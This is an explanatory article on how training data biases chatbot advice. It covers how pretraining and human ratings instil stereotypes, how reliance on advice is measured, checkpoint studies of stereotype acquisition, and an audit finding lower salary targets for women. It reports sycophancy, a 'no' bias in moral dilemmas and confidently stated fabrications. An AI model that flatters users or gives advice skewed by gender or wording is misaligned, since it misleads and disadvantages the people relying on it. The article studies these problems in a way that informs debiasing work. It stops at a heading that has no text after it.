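# Bias from training data in chatbot advice: how it arises, why it persuades and when people act on it

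## How chatbots learn from human text, and how reliance on their advice is measured

A chatbot is a computer program that answers in ordinary language. Current ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous amount of human writing to produce text. People ask chatbots about symptoms, salaries, quarrels and voting. The answers reflect the knowledge and tone of the writing the model learned from, but also its stereotypes and mistakes. Researchers call a systematic tilt of this sort bias. How much damage it does depends on how far people rely on the advice and whether they can tell good advice from bad. Psychologists were studying both questions long before chatbots could give advice.

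### Pretraining and post-training

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. The first and longer stage is pretraining. The developer gathers the training data, or corpus, mostly web pages, books and code, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability, and repeats this process an immense number of times. The model learns grammar and medical facts without anyone programming them in, because both improve its predictions.

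Prejudice improves its forecasts too. Suppose a corpus holds ten thousand sentences in which a pronoun refers back to a nurse, and in eight thousand of them the pronoun is "she". With nothing else to go on, the best-scoring forecast is 80% "she", and a model that put the chance at 50% would score worse. The score makes no distinction between the fact that nurses work in hospitals and the assumption that they are women, since both are regularities in the text. Writing can then sharpen the tilt. A chatbot that always chose the likeliest word would write "she" every time, so that 80% in the corpus became 100% in the answers. (Most systems choose words with some randomness, which softens this.)

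The corpus is also not a fair sample of what people think. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) traces how collecting and cleaning the text narrow the sample. The developers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, collected pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to. A 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. In surveys of Wikipedia's contributors, 8.8 to 15% were women or girls. When cleaning one large corpus, its makers removed every page containing any of about 400 listed words, most of them sexual. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that this also reduced the amount of writing by LGBTQ people about themselves.

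A pretrained model continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns it into an assistant. For GPT-4, released in 2023, OpenAI had people write example answers for the model to imitate. People also ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a separate model learned to predict their rankings. OpenAI then trained the chatbot to produce answers that this separate model scored highly. This ranking method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It lets a developer discourage slurs and dangerous instructions, and it keeps much of the ugliest material in the training text out of the chatbot's answers.

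Training on human ratings also brings in the raters' weaknesses. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) describe how racial prejudice and stigma about mental illness can enter with the pretraining text, while subtler habits enter with the ratings, because raters, like everyone else, enjoy hearing that they are right. The researchers also note that chatbots write fluently and confidently whether or not the content is accurate, which they attribute to a training objective that favours plausible text over true text. Chatbots thus emulate the manner of a doctor or a friend even when their advice is poor.

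### Four things called bias

Stereotypes about groups are the most familiar kind of bias from training data. Bender and colleagues cite work on BERT, an early Google language model, which linked phrases about people with disabilities to more negative words. The same researchers also found that gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction were overrepresented in texts that discuss mental illness. In advice, a stereotype shows up when two users who differ only in name or sex get different answers to the same question. Researchers look for this with audit studies, in which they send a model requests that are identical except for such details.

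Political slant is a lean toward one side of a disputed question. It is hard to identify and trace, partly because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be, and partly because the slant may come from the corpus, the raters or a deliberate choice by the developer. Users may not notice it. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) gives examples where a model answers two users with opposite leanings in the same even-handed tone, and both answers favour the side that the model picks when forced to choose.

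Common factual errors are relatively easy to test for because there is a right answer to compare against. People repeat misconceptions in print, and models learn them from that text. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 repeated many popular misconceptions about radioactivity. Such errors differ from one-off inventions, such as a made-up book title, which are wrong but don't lean in any particular direction.

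Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the best-known behavior that post-training adds. A sycophantic chatbot may encourage one user to leave a job and another to stay, depending on what each seems to want, whereas one with a fixed bias would push both the same way. The difference matters for diagnosis because removing every stereotype from the training corpus would still leave a chatbot sycophantic. Only experiments with real users can show how sycophancy affects their decisions.

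### From a biased answer to harm

Biased advice harms the person who asked for it in several steps: the chatbot gives a biased answer, the user believes it, the user acts on it, and the action does harm. Plain errors cause harm through the same steps. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. An incident like this shows that the early steps can follow one another in real life, but not how often they do.

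Most studies test only one step in the process that leads from biased training data to people acting on biased advice, and evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. An audit study can show that a chatbot answers men and women differently, even if no women have read the answers. Surveys can find that people trust chatbots without measuring whether they act on that trust.

People can rate one adviser more highly than another without acting differently. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 572 people, some of whom served as advisers. The others could win £97 in a lottery and decided how much of it they would give to a malaria charity, after chatting with ChatGPT, chatting with another participant or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbot as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human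 advisers, with differences of about 0.9 standard deviations. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant. When advisers named a sum, the chatbot's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90, so following either would have led to similar donations. The similar donations therefore don't show that people ignored the chatbot.

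Ibrahim and colleagues note that people rely on a system to save time or effort as well as out of trust, so someone may act on an answer they only half believe.

*From model failure to system harm*, an article on AI safety in healthcare, cites a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. This is strong evidence that biased advice changes professional judgments. In a hospital, though, a wrong diagnosis may not harm the patient, because a colleague or a later test may catch it.

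### Measures of reliance

Reliance means acting on advice or adopting its answer. It is behaviour, and Ibrahim and colleagues keep it apart from trust, which is a state of mind. The standard experiment has a person answer a question, shows them an adviser's answer, and then asks for a final answer. If the experimenter knows which advice was right, two rates follow:

Overreliance = wrong advice adopted ÷ all wrong advice given

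Underreliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice given

For example, a person might receive 20 pieces of advice, 12 right and 8 wrong, and adopt 9 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones. Their overreliance, the share of wrong advice they adopt, is 6/8, or 75%, and their underreliance, the share of right advice they reject, is 3/12, or 25%. Both figures are needed to show that they adopt right and wrong advice at the same rate and so cannot tell the two apart.

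A simple count of agreement has a flaw, since it includes people who would have given the same answer anyway. Many researchers therefore look only at how often people abandon their first answer for the adviser's, a measure known as the switch fraction. For numerical estimates they use the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Reliance on advice can be measured as the fraction of the distance people move from their first guess toward the advice, called the weight they give it. Someone who guesses that a man weighs 140 pounds, hears an adviser say 160 and settles on 145 has moved 5 of the 20 pounds, which gives the advice a weight of 0.25. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people usually move only 30 to 35% of the way toward advice. When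 the adviser is a single randomly chosen person, they would generally do better to average the two estimates, a weight of 0.5. The measure doesn't account for the quality of the advice, so moving a quarter of the way toward an absurd figure would also score 0.25.

These measures don't fit chatbots well, because advice doesn't arrive at a single moment in a conversation, and an answer may be right in one paragraph and wrong in the next. Ibrahim and colleagues ask what to record when a user accepts a chatbot's argument for option A and then picks option B. They suggest tracking influence turn by turn and judging reliance by the outcome for the user, perhaps weeks later if the advice concerns personal matters. Most experiments still use the older measures because the experiments need a question with a known answer.

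### When following advice helps

Whether reliance does any good depends on how accurate the adviser is compared with the person. Let f be the share of questions on which a person follows the advice, p the accuracy of the advice and a the person's own accuracy. On the share f, the person gives the adviser's answer and is right at the rate p, which contributes f × p to their total accuracy. On the remaining 1 − f they give their own answer and are right at the rate a. Altogether:

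Accuracy = f × p + (1 − f) × a = a + f × (p − a)

The second form shows that following advice helps only if p exceeds a, and that the gain or loss grows in proportion to reliance. The formula assumes that the person is equally likely to follow right and wrong advice, and that the questions they answer themselves are no easier or harder for them than the rest.

The same chatbot can help a novice and harm someone who knows the subject. Suppose a person receives 20 pieces of advice and follows 75% of them, and the chatbot is right 60% of the time. If the person would score 50% alone, the advice raises their score to 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 57.5%. If they would score 70% alone, it lowers their score to 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 62.5%.

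An adviser who is less accurate than the person being advised can still help if that person can spot the adviser's mistakes. Suppose someone who scores 70% alone has an adviser who is right 60% of the time, and follows 90% of the correct advice but only 30% of the incorrect advice. They then follow the advice on 66% of questions, which gives them correct answers to 54% of all questions. If they still get 70% of the remaining questions right, that adds about 24 points, for a total of roughly 78%.

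Bias makes misplaced trust harder to spot, because a chatbot's accuracy (p) is an average. A chatbot might be right 90% of the time overall but only 50% of the time on questions about one group of people. A user who has learned from experience to accept all its advice trusts it about the right amount on average, but too much on questions about that group. If the user would score 70% alone in both cases, accepting everything raises their accuracy by 20 points overall and lowers it by 20 points on those questions.

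### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Findings on whether people rely too much or too little on machines seem to contradict each other. Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers both omission errors, where people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, where they follow a machine that is wrong.

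*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. The experimenters simulated the AI and planted its errors, so these figures measure deference to supposed AI advice, not how often real products mislead radiologists.

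Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to prefer a human forecaster to a better algorithm. In their experiments, people turned away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes but forgave similar mistakes by humans. People in the control groups chose the algorithm more often than the human. Other researchers often cite the paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, but Logg and colleagues show that the finding was narrower.

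Logg and colleagues found the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in their experiments. In one, 202 people estimated a person's weight from a photograph and then all received the same advice, "163 pounds", which was one pound off the true weight. Some were told that the advice came from an algorithm, others that it came from earlier participants. The average weight of advice was 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human one. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and this underreliance reduced their accuracy.

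How people respond to machine advice depends on whether they have seen the machine fail, whether the alternative is another person's judgment or their own, and whether the question is one of fact or taste. The advice in these experiments consisted only of numbers and categories, whereas a chatbot also gives reasons in confident language. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that such language makes automation bias more likely, but found no direct test of this among the studies it covers.

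### Early warnings

The worry that people would believe a chatbot more than they should because it seems human is about as old as the chatbot. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built ELIZA in the 1960s to study conversation between people and machines and did not set out to invent the chatbot. As Weizenbaum explained in *ELIZA* (1966), the program was simple. It searched the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it and put the pieces into a stock reply, so that "I am very unhappy these days" could come back as "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, who can ask simple questions without seeming ignorant. Users credited the program with knowledge and insight, and some were very hard to convince that it was not human. Weizenbaum saw that people could mistake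 an illusion of understanding for judgment worth believing, and wrote, "A certain danger lurks there." ELIZA could show the effect of imitating a person, but it had no training data from which to inherit a bias.

In 2021, Bender and colleagues connected bias in training data to the way people read fluent text. They called a language model a "stochastic parrot", meaning a system that strings words together according to how they combine in its training data, without reference to meaning. They also warned that people read fluent text as if someone had considered it carefully and were accountable for it, so they are less likely to resist the bias it contains. This warning doesn't depend on the claim about meaning, which has become less convincing as models have become more capable.

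When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it similarly warned that the model still made things up, and did so more convincingly than earlier GPT models, in an authoritative tone and alongside accurate details. OpenAI expected overreliance to grow as models improved, because mistakes would become rarer and harder to notice. Some of its early studies suggested that cautious wording might add to the problem, because users came to trust a model that sounded careful.

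## Stereotypes traced through a model's training

A developer who wants to remove a chatbot's stereotypes needs to know when the model acquired them. Removing stereotypes that come from pretraining may require training a new model from scratch on a different corpus, while removing those that come from post-training is far cheaper. Companies seldom publish anything but the finished model, so outsiders usually can't tell at which stage the stereotypes arose.

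Some research groups publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured stereotypes in more than 780 of them. Most came from two families of open models, OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI and the older Pythia. The researchers didn't plant any bias in these models, and no users took part, so the study covers only the step from training text to model.

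### The paired-sentence test

The test uses pairs of sentences that differ in a word or so. In one pair, the first sentence describes Italy as full of "lazy" people and the second describes it as full of "diligent" people. The model assigns each sentence a probability, which the software adjusts for length. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence comes out as more probable:

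Bias score = pairs in which the stereotyped sentence is more probable ÷ all pairs

A score of 50% means the model favours the stereotype as often as its opposite, and a higher score means it favours the stereotype more often. The score doesn't measure how strong each preference is, so a slight preference for "lazy" counts the same as a strong one.

The pairs came from two standard collections. CrowS-Pairs has 1,677 of them in the version used here, covering ten categories such as race, religion and age. StereoSet contributed another 2,106 examples. These are the scores of the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), on CrowS-Pairs:

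| Point in training | All pairs | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.1% | 56.9% | 52.6% | 20.7% |
| 0.5% of pretraining | 54.9% | 59.7% | 55.5% | 34.2% |
| 6.8% of pretraining | 58.1% | 63.4% | 58.5% | 43.2% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% | 64.7% | 59.4% | 43.2% |
| After post-training | 59.7% | 65.6% | 56.3% | 44.1% |

The religion column shows why 50% is a poor baseline for single categories. The model scored 21% before training, when its parameters were random, and an untrained Pythia model scored 27%. Random parameters hold no associations about religion, so scores that low probably come from accidents of wording, such as the length and spelling of the words that differ. During training, the religion score rose 23 points toward the stereotype, to 44%, while the gender score moved only 9 points toward it. Compared with 50%, the final religion score would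 look like a mild bias against religious stereotypes.

### Early learning, then a plateau

Yahia and colleagues define the acquisition of bias as the stretch of pretraining in which the score rises most sharply. For the one-billion-parameter model, they put this within the first 130,000 of about 1.9 million steps, or 6.82% of pretraining. Much of it appears to have happened even earlier. In the table, almost two thirds of the score's 13.6-point rise over pretraining came in the first 0.5%, by which time the model had read about 21 billion of 4 trillion tokens.

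The model gained basic language ability over the same period. At the 6.8% mark it had reached about 70% of its final score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a story passage. It kept improving at language and at science questions long after the bias score levelled off.

The overall score then barely changed during post-training, but some category scores did. Between the end of pretraining and the finished chatbot, the race score fell by about 3 points and the nationality score rose from 53.2% to 57.9%. Some categories are too small for such shifts to mean much. Physical appearance, for example, has 72 pairs, so each pair that flips moves its score by 1.4 points.

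### Word associations in the corpus

Two quantities that both rise early and flatten later will correlate even if they are unrelated, so the shared timing is weak evidence that stereotypes and language ability have a common source. Yahia and colleagues suspected that the model learns both from which words occur together, and they examined the corpus to check.

Raw counts are a bad guide here because common words turn up near everything. The researchers used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

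PMI(x, y) = log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

Here P(x) is the probability that a passage contains the word x, and P(x, y) is the probability that it contains both x and y. Suppose that in a corpus of one million passages, "Italy" appears in 1,000, "lazy" in 2,000 and "diligent" in 8,000, and that "Italy" appears with each of the other two words in 8 passages. By chance, "Italy" and "lazy" would appear together in 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.002 = 2 passages. The actual number is four times that, so their PMI is log₂ 4 = 2. "Italy" and "diligent" would appear together in 8 passages by chance, which matches the actual number, so their PMI is log₂ 1 = 0. The difference, 2 − 0 = 2, is positive, so this corpus leans toward the stereotype even though "Italy" appears equally often with both words.

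Yahia and colleagues made this calculation for each pair in their tests, counting words as together if they appeared within 40 words of each other in a sample of the model's own corpus. They checked whether the model favoured the stereotype more in pairs where the corpus leaned toward it more, after adjusting for sentence length and word frequency. They found no such relationship in the untrained models. From step 2,000 onward, the relationship was present in both OLMo and Pythia and on both collections of pairs, and in OLMo it stayed fairly steady through post-training.

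This is better evidence than the timing because it ties particular stereotypes in the model to particular patterns in the text. It doesn't prove cause, since the researchers did not remove the passages with those patterns and retrain the model. PMI also doesn't measure what a passage means, so a writer who mocks the idea that Italians are lazy raises the PMI of "Italy" and "lazy" as much as one who asserts it.

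The correlation alone doesn't show whether a corpus exaggerates real differences or only records them, but for jobs, the corpus can be compared with employment statistics. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) looked up 220 occupations in Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo model. Only 28 appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The corpus underrepresented women relative to the US workforce, and the pretrained model underrepresented them slightly more when it wrote about the same occupations.

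### Different text, different random starts

If bias comes from the training corpus, changing the corpus should change the bias. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 one-billion-parameter models from another research project, which had trained each model on a different data recipe and kept everything else the same. Some recipes drew on different web collections, some left out a source such as computer code, and others kept only the documents that an automatic filter rated highly.

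Removing Reddit had mixed effects, even though it seems an obvious source to leave out because its users skewed young and male in the survey that Bender and colleagues cite. The gender scores moved closer to 50% on both collections, but the race score rose on one and fell on the other, and the overall CrowS-Pairs score hardly changed (56.2% with Reddit, 56.3% without). Every source that the recipes removed from this corpus, Reddit included, raised the score for physical appearance on CrowS-Pairs and for religion on StereoSet.

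Filtering for quality had effects that were just as erratic. Keeping the top 10% of documents according to one filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points in one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 in another. The largest drop, from 59.2% to 52.0%, came from a much stricter filter that kept only the 3% of documents rated highest as educational text. That drop is larger than sampling error would explain. On StereoSet, the same filter lowered the score by only 2 points, to 60.0%. All 25 models scored above 50% on both collections.

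Chance also affects a model's bias scores. Before training starts, software fills the network with random numbers and shuffles the text, using a number called the seed to determine both. Ten Pythia models of 410 million parameters, trained on the same text with different seeds, followed similar paths and ended with CrowS-Pairs scores between 48.8% and 52.8%. Their scores for physical appearance ranged from 46% to 65%, though that category has only 72 pairs. The seed with the most neutral score on CrowS-Pairs was not the most neutral on StereoSet, so a developer can't simply train several models and keep the most neutral one.

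How biased these ten models appear also depends on the test. They averaged 51.3% on CrowS-Pairs, which is close to neutral, and 58.3% on StereoSet.

### What post-training leaves in place

A model's score could stay the same while the way it arrives at that score changes. Yahia and colleagues therefore examined the internal workings of three small models (OLMo 2, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5) before and after post-training. They used activation patching, which alters a network's internal signals (its activations) to find out which ones produce a result.

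It takes three runs. In the first, the model reads a pair of sentences normally while software records the activations. In the second, the researchers add random noise to the word that names the group, such as "Italy", which weakens the preference for the stereotype. In the third, they keep the noise but put back one of the recorded activations, and see how much of the lost preference returns:

Share recovered = (restored preference − noisy preference) ÷ (normal preference − noisy preference)

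In OLMo 2 before post-training, gender-stereotyped sentences had an average advantage of 0.241, in units of log-probability per token. Adding noise to the word that identified the group cut this by 0.096, to 0.145, so about 60% of the preference remained. Restoring the activation for that word at the first layer of the network recovered 70% of the loss. Other clues in the sentence may explain some of the remaining preference. One word may also fit the sentence better, whoever the sentence is about, in which case the test partly measures something other than stereotypes.

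The researchers then put the pretrained model's activations into the post-trained model, and vice versa. The swapped activations worked about as well as each model's own. At the group word in the first layer, the share recovered differed by no more than 0.024. Post-training changed the strength of the preferences modestly and in no consistent direction. For example, stereotypes about professions grew 14% stronger in OLMo and 9% weaker in Llama.

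Yahia and colleagues conclude that post-training preserves the internal representation of bias. This is less surprising given how little post-training changed the models' parameters. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of parameters point in exactly the same direction, the versions before and after post-training scored 0.995 for OLMo and 0.9999 for Qwen. Yet changes this small are enough to turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions, so they could also change how a stereotype affects its answers.

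### Swapping the fine-tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used an experiment to address the same question for a different sort of bias. They studied 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment. One is anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward itself. To test for it, they asked a model what share of a budget to allocate, then asked again after mentioning 74%. The bias score is the difference between the answers, scaled to run from −1 to 1.

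The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, on the example answers each model's developers had used and on the other model's examples, with three seeds for every combination. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, here as part of post-training. Biases that come from the examples should be similar in models fine-tuned on the same set, whereas biases that come from pretraining should be similar in models with the same pretrained base.

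The pretrained model clearly mattered more than the fine-tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues grouped the models by each and calculated a silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for groups that overlap. Grouping by pretrained model gave 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data gave 0.028, and random grouping gave 0.014. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned. But 0.104 is still a low score, and most of the variation between models follows neither grouping neatly.

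OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in their corpora, so "pretraining" here covers all of these differences. The fine-tuning used only example answers and did not include training on human ratings, which Dohnány and colleagues blame for subtler habits such as agreeing with the user.

The scores before fine-tuning complicate the title's claim that pretraining plants the biases. One test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. On valid arguments, the pretrained versions of OLMo and T5 scored 0.04 and −0.03, both indistinguishable from zero. After each model's original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Itzhak and colleagues explain this with a "latent bias" that pretraining creates and fine-tuning reveals. That explanation fits the results of the swap, but someone who measured only the behaviour would have concluded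 that fine-tuning introduced the bias.

### A bias towards "no"

One bias in chatbot advice seems to come from training. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave chatbots and people the same moral dilemmas. The chatbots endorsed inaction more often than people did, which exaggerates a human tendency called omission bias. Most of the chatbots also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, while people did not.

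404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the second bias with a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A chatbot with this bias answers no whether you ask if you should leave the call to help or if you should stay on it, so you could get opposite advice about the same dilemma depending on how you phrase it. In dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, the wording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and those of the four chatbots by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

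To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly, and the pretrained version showed neither. The pretrained result could mean only that the model is bad at answering questions, since random answers show no consistent bias. The third version, Centaur, makes this explanation less likely. Other researchers had fine-tuned it on data from psychology experiments, and it didn't show the biases either. Fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't produce the biases, which probably come from whatever the developer did to produce good chatbot behaviour. However, the comparison covers only one model family and doesn't separate the effect of training on example answers from that of training on human ratings.

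These results conflict less with those of Itzhak and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. In both papers, a pretrained model showed little of the bias being tested and a fine-tuned one showed a lot. Itzhak and colleagues add that the same fine-tuning can shift two pretrained models in different directions. Neither finding contradicts the stability of the sentence scores, because a model can learn to associate "Italy" with "lazy" and develop a habit of answering "no" at different points in training.

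### Whether debiasing must happen in pretraining

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires intervention during pretraining. Their evidence shows that ordinary post-training leaves these associations largely intact, at least in small models. But they measured the models as released and did not train any of them specifically to lower the score, so their results don't rule out that post-training designed for that purpose could remove the stereotypes.

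The evidence that debiasing works in pretraining is also weak. Across 25 recipes, most changes to the text reduced one bias and increased another, and even the strictest filter barely changed the StereoSet score. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that balancing the data can help with social biases, but that cognitive biases pervade language and are harder to correct. The 25 recipes varied sources and filters, but none balanced how the text portrays different groups, so they did not test that remedy.

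Post-training can also change what a model writes while its underlying associations persist. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked four successive versions of OLMo 3 to write stories about workers in 15 occupations, but didn't specify the worker's gender. Compared with the pretrained model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferences between answers, and 3.14 times after a final stage with automatic scores. If half of the pretrained model's workers had been women, odds 3.14 times as high would mean that 76% were women after the final stage.

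Part of the first jump may come from the prompts, because the pretrained model had to continue a text while the later versions received an instruction. This difference doesn't affect the later increases. Gadhia and colleagues looked for the cause in the example answers and found only 7.7% more female words than male ones, too few to explain the shift. Post-training raised the number of women across occupations, but the pretrained model's stereotypes about which jobs are women's work persisted.

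Developers therefore have reason to work on both stages. A cleaner corpus would not remove a habit of saying "no" that comes from chatbot training. Gadhia and colleagues' stories show that post-training can shift the overall balance between men and women without changing the stereotypes about jobs.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to the chatbots people consult. The largest model that Yahia and colleagues tested has 13 billion parameters, and the ones they patched have 1 to 1.5 billion. They also used BBQ, a test closer to real use. Its questions include whether a janitor or a scientist failed classes in high school, when the text gives no way of knowing. The two smaller OLMo 2 models tended to pick the same answer letter whatever the question, even after post-training, which may have pushed their bias scores toward zero.

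The main results thus depend on which of two prewritten sentences a model assigns the higher probability, which does not establish what advice it would give. A model that rates "lazy" as the more likely word may still give an Italian user the same career advice as anyone else, and a model with a neutral score may still suggest that a woman ask for a lower salary than it would suggest to a man.

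## Job negotiation advice that differs for women and men

In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) tested whether chatbots advise women and men differently on how much to ask for after a job offer and which other terms to raise. They ran two audit studies that varied the candidate's gender. They planted no bias and recruited no job seekers, so the work covers only the step from a trained model to biased advice.

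The first study was exploratory and used 6,000 open-ended requests. Born and colleagues modelled the wording on how experienced professionals had used an AI negotiation coach during executive courses at two US universities. Each request gave the candidate's gender, age (35 or 45) and occupation (marketing manager, IT manager or management consultant) but little else, which left the model a lot of freedom in what to advise.

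The second study used 80,000 requests, divided equally among four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. This time the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance result as a prediction. The requests signalled gender only through first names and pronouns, and all the names were stereotypically White so that differences in race would not confuse the comparison. Each model recommended a target salary and a salary range, then ranked 25 negotiable terms that the researchers had compiled from the answers in the first study.

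### The salary gaps

In the first study, men received higher salary targets than women in all six combinations of age and occupation. The average gap was $2,408, with a 95% confidence interval of $2,097 to $2,720. All four models in the second study recommended more for men, with gaps ranging from $1,594 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The pooled gap in the second study was $5,820, but its direction is much better established than its size. Born and colleagues put little weight on the figure because it depends on how much each model counts toward it. Every model answered 20,000 requests, so the pooled gap is roughly a simple average of the four models' gaps, and leaving out Claude would reduce it to about $2,500. Real users don't divide equally among the four models.

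The models also gave men wider salary ranges to negotiate within. Claude's ranges spanned $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women on average.

### What to negotiate for

In the open-ended answers, standard terms such as retirement and health benefits came up about equally often in advice to women and men, but less standard terms did not. Advice to women contained 80% of the mentions of childcare support and 69% of the mentions of parental leave, while advice to men contained 89% of the mentions of client engagement and 61% of the mentions of stock options and other equity.

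The ranking task in the second study gave a cleaner comparison, since every model had to place the same 25 terms in order. These are some of the largest differences across the four models:

| Term | Odds ratio (women compared with men) |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
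| Severance package | 0.73 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options or other equity | 0.61 |

An odds ratio above 1 means the models tended to rank the term higher for women, and one below 1 means they tended to rank it higher for men. If a man had a 50% chance of finding remote work in the top half of his list, odds 2.32 times as high would give a woman a 70% chance. The models ranked 10 terms significantly higher for women and 14 significantly higher for men. Only wellness programmes showed no significant difference, even though the open-ended advice had mentioned mental health and wellness mostly to women.

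To find out whether the differences followed traditional gender roles, Born and colleagues asked 500 US adults to rate each term from −10 (strongly associated with a breadwinner) to +10 (strongly associated with a caregiver). The researchers then compared these ratings with how much more important the models ranked each term for men than for women. The more strongly people associated a term with caregiving, the less the models tended to prioritise it for men relative to women (rank correlation −0.71). The estimate is imprecise because there were only 25 terms (95% interval −0.86 to −0.45), but the relationship appeared in all four models.

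The correlation shows that the advice matches a common stereotype, but not where the models got it. Yahia and colleagues traced stereotypes in smaller models to early pretraining. Born and colleagues cannot tell whether the bias in the negotiation advice comes from pretraining, human ratings, a developer's standing instructions to the model or the way the software picks words.

### What the gap could cost

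A gap in starting pay grows with every percentage raise. If two people start $2,408 apart and both receive 3% raises every year, the difference in their total pay over 30 years is:

2,408 × (1 + 1.03 + 1.03² + … + 1.03²⁹) = 2,408 × (1.03³⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.03 ≈ $114,600

By the thirtieth year, the annual gap has grown to about $5,700. The same calculation gives about $76,000 for Llama's gap and $757,000 for Claude's. It assumes that the whole gap in advice becomes a gap in pay, that the pay gap lasts even if either person changes jobs, and that a dollar in 30 years is worth the same as a dollar today.

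Born and colleagues did not measure whether anyone follows the advice. If a man and a woman had the same salary in mind and each moved 30% of the way toward the chatbot's figure, the low end of the usual range that Logg and colleagues report, their requests would differ by $722 instead of $2,408. The 30-year loss would then be about $34,000 if their employers paid what they asked. Born and colleagues cite decades of evidence that people's expectations before a negotiation affect its outcome, so some effect on pay is plausible, but its size is unknown.

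### Whether the advice reflects real preferences

The models may simply be predicting what women and men want. If women on average care more about flexible work and men care more about pay, a human coach who knew only a client's gender might make the same guess.

Born and colleagues reply that these users had stated no preferences and mentioned no family responsibilities. Applying a group's average to someone who has revealed nothing about their own wishes is what economists call statistical discrimination, even if the average is accurate. The researchers also argue that preferences depend on circumstances, citing a study in which women's and men's stated preferences for family-friendly terms became more alike once the long-term cost in pay was made clear.

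Women's preferences could explain why remote work ranks higher on a woman's list, but they explain differences in salary advice less well. A woman who would give up some pay for remote work still does better to start from the same figure as a man and get something in return for coming down. A model might instead be predicting what women currently earn or ask for, in which case its advice would carry the existing pay gap into the next negotiation. A chatbot could avoid much of the guessing about terms by asking users what matters to them.

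### Why a single user cannot see the bias

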